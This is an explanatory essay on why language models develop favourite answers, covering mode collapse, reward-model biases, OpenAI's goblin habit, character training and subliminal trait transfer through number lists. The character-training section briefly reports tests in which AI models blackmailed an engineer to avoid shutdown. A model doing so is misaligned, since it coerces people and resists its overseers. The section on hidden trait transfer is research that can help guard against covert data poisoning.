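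GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of reversal in a small simulation with two good answers. The less likely answer had a reward of 1.0 and the more likely one 0.75. The formula predicted that the favourite would change at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

### Possible does not mean likely

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse is often the optimal outcome under the training objective. With a weak penalty and unequal rewards, even perfect training with unlimited computing power would leave one dominant answer. Adding a bonus for high entropy, another common remedy, leads to the same exponential dependence on reward.

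Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write flawed steps of mathematical reasoning and another to detect the flaws. They use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus partly to avoid mode collapse, because the first model would be a poor opponent if it learned only one kind of mistake. Their argument relies on a lemma that any answer with a nonzero probability in the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum.

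The lemma is correct, and it follows from the formula above, because $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ is never zero when the reward is finite. It doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If two answers start with equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the lower-reward one keeps a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$, and about 1 in $3 \times 10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.001$. In both cases, an experiment with 30 or 100 draws would produce only one answer.

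The formula describes the endpoint of training, but real training may stop long before reaching it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, using a reward model to score its answers. One of their methods was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The average number of clearly different answers was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO. A second standard method brought it to 3.88. Both changes are well within the margin of error of about 0.25. A separate score for variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, so the answers narrowed somewhat but did not collapse.

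The reward also acts directly only on the prompts used in training. If "Name a cheese" isn't one of them, any change in the model's preference between gouda and cheddar is a side effect of training on other prompts. The formula can't give the size of such side effects.

The penalty in a developer's code may also differ from the one in the formula. Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible reply, so programs estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analysed four ways of doing this and found that only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. Another has an average effect of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The version that GRPO made popular also departs from the intended penalty, although training with it was stable. Two models with the same published $\beta$ may therefore have trained under quite different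 penalties.

### When several answers earn the same reward

Many tasks give every correct answer the same reward, typically 1, and every wrong answer 0. The exponential is then the same for all correct answers, so the optimum keeps their starting odds relative to each other. If a model chooses between two correct answers in a ratio of 60 to 40 before training, it should still do so afterwards, however weak the penalty.

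GX-Chen and colleagues tested a tie of this kind on Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$ and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most of them it was 1, which the starting model already favoured.

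The optimum only partly explains this result. If the starting model favoured 1 very strongly, keeping its original odds would look much like a collapse onto 1. But this wouldn't explain the runs that settled on 2, because the formula never reverses the order of two answers with equal rewards. Something that happened during training must have led those runs to 2.

Sinha and colleagues offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. A model learns from the answers it samples, so it receives more reinforcement for an answer it already gives often. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. In an idealised version of training without a penalty, the odds between two answers change at the rate

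$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the more probable one gains on the other. As it gains, its updates become larger still.

The size of the effect depends on how many replies go unrewarded at the start. Suppose a model answers "1" in the right format 3% of the time and "2" 2% of the time, and everything else earns nothing. Under the equation, the odds of "1" over "2" start at 1.5 to 1 and reach about 6 to 1 when unrewarded replies have fallen to 10%, then about 17 to 1 when they have fallen to 1%. If the model starts with 54% "1", 36% "2" and only 10% unrewarded replies, the odds reach just 2.4 to 1 when unrewarded replies have fallen to 1%.

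Sinha and colleagues' equation implies that a leading answer gains only while there are worse answers for it to displace, which is a narrower claim than their statement that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. If every answer earns the same reward, no answer is better than average, so all the advantages are zero and the odds don't change. Nearly any cheese is an acceptable reply to "Name a cheese", so equal rewards alone would do little to strengthen a preference for cheddar. Small differences in a reward model's scores are a more likely cause.

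Real training also involves chance, because each update uses a limited sample. Early on, a slightly less likely answer may come up more often by luck, become the most likely answer and then be reinforced by the same feedback. This could explain the runs that settled on 2. It would also mean two copies of one model could settle on different answers, even when trained on the same data with the same rewards.

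The KL penalty works against this feedback by pulling the odds back towards their starting value. Given enough time, it would restore them, but when $\beta$ is small the pull is weak and training may end before that happens.

Sinha and colleagues also show that removing the feedback can prevent the collapse. They trained a program to move around a grid with four equally rewarding areas. GRPO, even with an entropy bonus, put most of the probability on one area. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the sample, the program learned to reach all four. GX-Chen and colleagues instead added to the reward of the less likely correct answer, and many of their runs with the numbers 1 and 2 ended with the two almost equally common.

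Other researchers are studying how a model's starting point affects the outcome. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates the same rich-get-richer process with a simple simulation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour, but the question also applies to harmless habits. For example, a model gets no reward for using a favourite name in a mathematics exercise, so if training on such exercises makes the name more common, some pressure other than direct reward must be responsible.

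### Why familiar answers gain

Reward differences between acceptable answers may also come from the people who rate them. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this makes raters favour typical text, and they call the tendency typicality bias. They use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

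$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Among answers that are equally useful, only the second term varies. Putting it into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The bias therefore raises the reference distribution to a power $\gamma$ above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$, except that the change is built into the model's weights.

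To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then checked whether people rated the more typical reply as more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

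An $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 0.03 would give a power of 20, but this figure doesn't apply directly to real training. The researchers measured typicality as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. For a 200-token reply, the corresponding $\alpha$ is 200 times smaller, so the power at the same $\beta$ is only about 1.1. The two measures are the same for a one-token answer, but $\alpha$ was estimated from ratings of chatbot replies, and people may judge a single word differently.

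Equally correct replies can also differ in clarity or completeness. A base model may give clear writing a higher probability, so part of the estimated bias could be a justified preference for better replies. Zhang and colleagues also checked other preference datasets, where people preferred the more typical reply in about 54% to 62% of pairs. Most of those datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so some replies may have been preferred because they were more accurate. The evidence for a bias towards typical text is reasonable, but the strength of that bias for questions such as "Name a cheese" is unknown.

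Whatever its cause, the narrowing does not erase what the model learned about other answers. When asked to name a US state, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. But Claude 4 Sonnet gave a wider picture when asked for several states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

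### How two siblings can settle on opposite answers

A power well above 1 can greatly enlarge a small difference between related models. As an illustration, take two sibling models that choose among cheddar, gouda and brie. After supervised fine-tuning, sibling A gives them 36%, 34% and 30% of the time, and sibling B gives them 34%, 36% and 30%. The table shows what happens if training raises each model's own distribution to a power:

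| Power | A: cheddar / gouda / brie | B: cheddar / gouda / brie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 36% / 34% / 30% | 34% / 36% / 30% |
| 5 | 46% / 35% / 19% | 35% / 46% / 19% |
| 20 | 74% / 24% / 2% | 24% / 74% / 2% |
| 100 | 99.7% / 0.3% / 0% | 0.3% / 99.7% / 0% |

At the start, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the siblings is 0.0004 bits, too small for any experiment with 30 runs to detect. At a power of 20 it is 0.20 bits, and at 100 it is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. Someone who tested only the finished models would see two firm and opposite preferences, and might look for an equally large cause in the training data. The actual cause would be an initial difference of two percentage points, which a few fine-tuning examples or another random seed could produce.

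The illustration assumes that each model's reward follows its own starting distribution. Typicality bias doesn't necessarily work that way, because what human raters find familiar doesn't depend on which model gave the answer. If the same raters judge both models, and their sense of what is familiar matches A's starting distribution, then at the same strength of bias A still ends up with 74% cheddar, but B now ends up with 72% cheddar. A shared bias therefore makes the siblings' answers more alike, which helps to explain why so many assistants name the same tree, but on its own it doesn't explain well why related models differ.

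Two models are more likely to develop opposite favourite answers if training reinforces each model's early preference, as in the equation from Sinha and colleagues. This can also happen if different scorers rate the two models' answers.

### Scorers with preferences of their own

A reward model is usually a language model trained further to give scores instead of text, so it starts with the tendencies of its own base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those tendencies survive in ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

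Researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared the ranks of agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negative questions, such as one asking for the worst thing ever.

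The difference is moderate. Even the Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

The ten reward models also differ in their training data, which could have caused the gap. But one developer trained two of them on the same preference data, and their highest-scoring answers still differed. These were versions of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and versions of "Freedom" for the Llama-based one.

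Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in the probabilities of the underlying language models, both the chat versions and those that had only been pretrained. They compared each of seven Llama 3 chat models with each of three Gemma 2 chat models. In all 21 comparisons, "Freedom" was more characteristic of the Llama model and "Love" of the Gemma model.

 The gap also tended to widen with model size.

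The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families, using the same preference data and settings for each. The difference appeared again, and it persisted when they changed the source and amount of the data.

How closely an assistant follows a reward model's scores depends on $\beta$ and on the length of training. If "Freedom" scores only 0.1 higher than "Love" and $\beta$ is 0.01, the optimum multiplies the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by 22,000, as before. Two assistants could therefore share a base model, fine-tuning data and human preference data, yet move towards different answers because one developer built its reward model on Llama and the other on Gemma. Developers of closed models rarely say which model they built their reward model on, so outsiders usually can't check whether this happened.

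## Character training and rewards that create a habit by accident

A reward can favour one answer over another without anyone intending it. In character training, developers train a model towards descriptions of traits such as curiosity or humour. These descriptions don't mention favourite cheeses or numbers, so any effect on such trivial preferences would be a side effect. The best-documented side effect of this kind is a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced to a reward for a playful personality.

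### From a list of traits to a trained character

Companies publish few details of how they train character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete method, with its code, data and weights, in *Open Character Training*. They applied it to chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and gave each model 11 personas in turn, including a humorous one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one.

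The method starts from a constitution, here a list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next step is direct preference optimisation (DPO). A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model being trained answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains it to make the teacher's answers more likely relative to its own.

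In the last step, the model writes its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune the model on these 12,000 texts so that it learns details of the character that the constitution leaves out. A Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Invented details like this become training data, and an invented favourite food could too.

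To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. A judging model identified the trait in each reply. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable. After training on the loving persona, the average correlation was 0.87, and each model's preferences were stronger.

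Training on one constitution therefore made models from three companies more alike. Some of that convergence may come from GLM 4.5 Air, which was both the teacher for all three models and the judge. DPO moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the teacher's answers from its own. That includes the teacher's usual names and examples as well as the intended trait, so changing the teacher could change a model's favourites even if the constitution stays the same.

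Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it plays a crucial role in training. The earlier version focused more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgement in particular situations, according to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses such a document in training. Anthropic first trains a base model on model-written documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, using much the same method as in pretraining. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chats that show good answers to difficult questions, followed by reinforcement learning in a variety of settings.

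To make one set of training chats, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a request from a user with an ethical dilemma, improved the request and drafted an answer. It then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. The researchers trained some models on the drafts and others on the rewritten answers, then tested them in fictional scenarios, such as one where an AI could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% for models trained on the drafts.

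Both methods rely heavily on text written by other models, and training on that text can teach a model the writer's habits as well as the intended lesson. A model could therefore come to prefer a particular cheese even though neither method selects for one.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include both words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

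The increase didn't look alarming at first, but the company and its users noticed an even bigger one after GPT-5.4 came out. A second investigation found that the words were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

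A prompt that asks for playfulness could produce some mentions of goblins by itself, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As the formula for the optimum shows, even a small but consistent gap in reward can multiply the odds of an answer many times.

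That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the creatures also appeared in responses without that prompt. OpenAI tracked the mention rates during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion.

We would expect an equal relative rise if training changed something that all contexts share. Suppose training adds the same amount $c$ to the score of "goblin" in every context. As long as the word remains rare, its probability grows by a factor of about $e^c$. With $c = 1$, a probability of 1% becomes about 2.7%, and a probability of 0.001% becomes about 0.0027%. The habit would be easy to notice in the first context but almost invisible in the second.

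Training data then brought the habit back. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the outputs that the model produces during training.
4. Some of these outputs become examples for SFT.
5. SFT makes the model still more likely to use the word.

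A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The company also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking began mentioning creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026).

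### How strong the evidence for the cause is

Few explanations of a model's habits rest on evidence this direct. When Parikh found "serendipity" in OLMo's fine-tuning data, that showed only that the word was there. OpenAI could inspect the reward itself and compare its scores for outputs on the same task. The habit was also most common under the personality that the reward was meant to encourage, and it grew as the model trained on that reward. Together, these findings show that the reward was a cause of the goblins in the Nerdy personality.

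The evidence that the habit spread to other conversations is weaker. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, and reports no comparison training run without the Nerdy reward. Something else in the training, such as another reward that favoured playful text, could therefore have raised the rate in both conditions.

An experiment on small open models shows that such transfer can happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on replies that always included the word "goblin". Every training example had the same system prompt, and the researchers then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under the training prompt and 50.5% under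 other prompts, and Qwen3-4B did so in 56.0% and 39.4%.

When the training prompt described a character called "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like OpenAI's Nerdy personality, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt. Its rate there was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average elsewhere. On this evidence alone, one might expect OpenAI's goblin habit to have stayed within the Nerdy personality too.

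A habit trained under one system prompt can spread to others if the model already had the habit without a prompt. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again under one character's prompt. Averaged over three characters, the gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the others was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier training. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had already risen with GPT-5.1, and later models may have learned from outputs that contained the word. If the habit was already part of the default assistant, further Nerdy training could have strengthened it everywhere.

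Zhao and colleagues explain these results by proposing that a model has one default character, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. The effects of training should then spread if training changes this character, but stay local if it changes only a character far from the default. To test this, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal representations from their default state. Across 15 prompts and four trained behaviours, the effects tended to spread less when this distance was larger, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

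They also tested a KL penalty that kept the model's answers close to the original ones when there was no system prompt. It cut Llama's goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1% without lowering the rate under the training prompt. However, these models learned from written examples, while OpenAI's learned from a reward, so the effects may differ in size.

The feedback loop also needs more than reused outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning on synthetic documents rarely strengthened a trait, which often stayed level or faded. It identifies preference optimisation as a more plausible way for a trait to grow between versions, because each round can select the outputs that show more of it. In OpenAI's loop, the reward selected for goblins in this way. Without that selection, reusing outputs might have preserved the goblins without making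 them more common.

### Why a verbal habit is different from a favourite

In the goblin case, the model used a word that nobody had asked for. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression or pattern that recurs with little connection to what the conversation needs. To identify a favoured word of this kind, a researcher checks whether it is more common in the model's output than in comparable texts.

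A word can become much more frequent without becoming a model's favourite, because a favourite has to be more common than the other answers to the same question. If one reply in 10,000 mentions a goblin, a 175% rise brings that to fewer than three in 10,000. An answer that rare would probably not appear once in a hundred replies to "Name a mythical creature".

Even if "goblin" is already a plausible answer, the same relative push might not make it the most likely one. Suppose a model answers "dragon" 60% of the time and "goblin" 5%, and training multiplies the odds of "goblin" by 2.75. Its share rises to about 13%, and "dragon" still leads with 55%. Overtaking "dragon" would require a factor of more than 12. A tic and a favourite could have the same kind of cause, but a favourite changes only if the push is large enough for another answer to overtake the leading one.

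OpenAI does not report asking its models to name a creature, so it isn't known whether "goblin" became their favourite answer to any question. Conversely, Claude Opus 4.5 always gave "Marcus" when asked for a random man's name, but that doesn't show that the name turns up in its replies about tax or gardening.

### How far a trained character spreads

If character training explains trivial favourites, its effects must reach questions that the training never covered. Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that they can. They trained a model on chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, then tested it in situations where the model itself had to act, using software tools. Training on only 3 million tokens of these chats improved the test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests.

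The effects of training on the documents and stories also carried over to different situations. In one experiment, a large set of them reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

A trained character can also persist when the model is told to abandon it. Maiya and colleagues told their models to stop any role-play and respond as their real selves. A classifier still recognised the trained personas more reliably, on average, than personas set by a system prompt alone. The researchers interpret this as a change in the assistant's default behaviour.

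Kutasov and colleagues also found signs of narrower effects. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests reduced misconduct on those tests, but broader audits showed no such improvement. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, so part of the trained behaviour seems to depend on the name.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the kind of training matters. Training on explanations of why an action is right carried over better than training on examples of the right action. Context is hardly an obstacle to character training carrying over to trivial favourites, since "Name a cheese" normally comes up in an ordinary chat, where the default character should be fully active. The subject is a bigger obstacle, because honesty has a bearing on how an assistant should handle blackmail but gives it no reason to prefer one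 cheese to another.

Maiya and colleagues also observe that their training changes how a model replies more than what it says. When asked where to buy steroids, the Llama models with different personas all declined, but one did so gently, another sarcastically, and a third with a comparison to rivers and stone. Similarly, a poetic assistant and a sarcastic one might name the same cheese in different tones.

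### Preferences that come from stories

Training on stories can change what a model chooses as well as how it writes. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 4,000 short stories in which one human character helps another with spreadsheets or offers emotional support. The helper always gives good advice and never mentions liking or disliking the task. Only the narration hints at a preference, for example by describing fingers that pause when someone mentions spreadsheets. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any that stated a preference openly.

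They then made the assistant choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, in both orders. They also tested a related choice that the stories never mentioned, between logic puzzles and requests for comforting books or films:

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets | Chose logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
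| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories therefore changed a choice that no character had stated, and the change extended to a related subject. This matters for commercial models because Anthropic uses stories in character training. If a model writes a story about honesty whose hero happens to enjoy one kind of work, training on that story could give another model the same taste.

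A character's influence on the assistant depends on the character's personality. In another experiment, half the stories had a helpful character who started talking about bees when told not to do something, and half had a dismissive character who talked about crows. The researchers swapped the animals so that neither animal had an advantage. The assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%.

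University affiliation had a similar effect, even though it played no part in the plot. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters with links to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for other universities. This suggests that a model's assistant character has associations that nobody wrote into its description. An assistant whose character resembles a Yale graduate might also name the cheese that the model associates with Yale graduates, though the study didn't test cheese preferences.

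The spreadsheet experiment also differs from a test of trivial favourites because all the stories in a set hinted at the same preference. The researchers did this to see whether the preference would transfer. Stories written to teach honesty might mention many different foods and kinds of work, and the influences of these mentions could largely cancel out.

### The untested link to favourites

No published experiment appears to have measured a model's favourite cheese, name or number before and after character training, so the claim that character training determines such favourites is untested.

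Two Claude models offer a small piece of indirect evidence that differences in character training don't always change a model's favourite name. Anthropic applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every commercial model from Opus 4.5 onwards, while only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail tests. Despite these documented differences, "Marcus" was the most common man's name from both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 under the plain wording in Smith's experiment. The different training might still have affected how consistently they gave the name.

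Maiya and colleagues released weights for all 11 personas on each of their three models, so it would be easy to test whether the personas' descriptions or the teacher's habits shape the models' favourites. Researchers could ask these 33 versions and the three originals a set of questions with one-word answers. If a persona's description influences favourites, versions with the same persona should move towards the same answers, whichever company made the original model. If the teacher's habits matter more, all 33 versions should move towards the answers of the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air.

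The test would also need models trained in the same way on text that describes no particular character. After fine-tuning on stories with no hint of a preference, Kimi-K2.6 still chose spreadsheets more often (43%, up from 36%), so a changed favourite could come from fine-tuning itself rather than the persona.

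## How preferences pass from one model to another

Much of the text developers use for fine-tuning comes from other models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Developers use it to give a small model some of a large one's abilities, but the student imitates whole answers, including details nobody intended. If the teacher's recipes usually contain gouda, the recipes in the student's training data will too.

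Models that share a base can develop different preferences if they learn from different teacher models, and unrelated models can develop similar preferences if they learn from the same teacher. Sun and colleagues showed both effects for writing style by fine-tuning base models on other models' replies. One of the two DeepSeek models that share a base also learned from a related reasoning model, which may explain some of the differences in their favourites. Learning from only a few teachers may also reduce variety, as in the OLMo 3 version that learned from the solutions of just two models.

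### Habits that a student copies

A student model shows traces of its teacher almost as soon as training begins. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) identifies a student's teacher by comparing the student with its own base model. The test correctly identified each of three teachers after the student had trained on 32 examples.

Models seem to pass on habits more easily than skill. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained several student models on the same prompts with answers from different teachers, and each student's typical reasoning length ended up close to its teacher's. But the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7 on a benchmark where Kimi-K3 scored 27.0.

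These traces can also survive later training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, examined twelve public models descended from two small Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the twelve had gone through further training without any new R1 answers. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech and compared short sequences of these labels. On all four sets of prompts, their method picked R1 as the teacher of all twelve. Because the method discards the words, it can't show whether the twelve models also share R1's preferences for particular things.

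### Owls in lists of numbers

A word such as "gouda" is at least visible in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a preference can also pass through data that never mentions it, which they call subliminal learning. They released the work in 2025, and it appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The main experiment has five steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
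2. The teacher receives unrelated requests, such as to continue a list of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports a test with GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. After training on numbers the teacher wrote, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. When the teacher had no favourite, the student named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control is necessary because training on any list of numbers could change a model's favourites. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

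In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility that some numbers have a connection to owls that the filter missed. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't do better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. The team also had other language models judge the data, and those models detected no sign of the preference either.

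Another control suggests that the arrangement of the numbers matters. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the replies, GPT-4.1 nano picked up much less of the preference, although it was trained on exactly the same numbers. If a single number had conveyed the preference for owls, shuffling should have made little difference.

In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found the effect only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. It also largely failed to appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

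### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for that failure. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), they showed that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the score of the number 47 is $w$, and the score of "owl" is $2w$. Training the teacher to favour owls raises $w$ by 0.1, which also raises the score of 47 by 0.1. A student from the same base is trained only on the teacher's numbers, but it can match the teacher's 47s only by raising its own $w$ by 0.1, and this raises its score for "owl" by 0.2. In a model from another base, the score of "owl" might be $-2w$, and training on the same numbers would make "owl" less likely.

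The same reasoning works for many weights. Let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

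$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$$

The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't determine how large the effect will be. It also applies only if training changed the teacher's weights, whereas the owl teacher had only a different system prompt.

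Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the links between animals and numbers are meaningful (such as cats and 9, because of cats' nine lives) or accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model, which suggests that accidental links cause much of the transfer. Such links would differ between base models, even if the models had learned from the same text.

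### Where the preference sits

Researchers have looked for the hidden signal in particular tokens. Zur and colleagues found that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely, and that putting "087" in a prompt can make a model favour owls. Schrodi and colleagues showed that a preference still passes without such linked tokens. They traced most of the signal to the few positions in the number lists at which teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stopped the transfer.

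Preference transfer seems to depend on the order of the numbers more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number overall. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a system prompt can have the same effect as a change in weights. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal representations to push its behaviour in one direction. The prompt about a favourite animal acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. The preference transferred when the researchers added the vector without the prompt, but almost none of it transferred when they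 kept the prompt and removed the vector from the teacher.

This explanation also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences for those that a steering vector could easily make Qwen2.5-7B favour tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's favourite animal, and none of these four preferences transferred.

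In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". Most of the change in the students' preference came from early layers of the network at the word "Qwen". When the researchers switched off the trained weights at that word alone, the preference nearly vanished.

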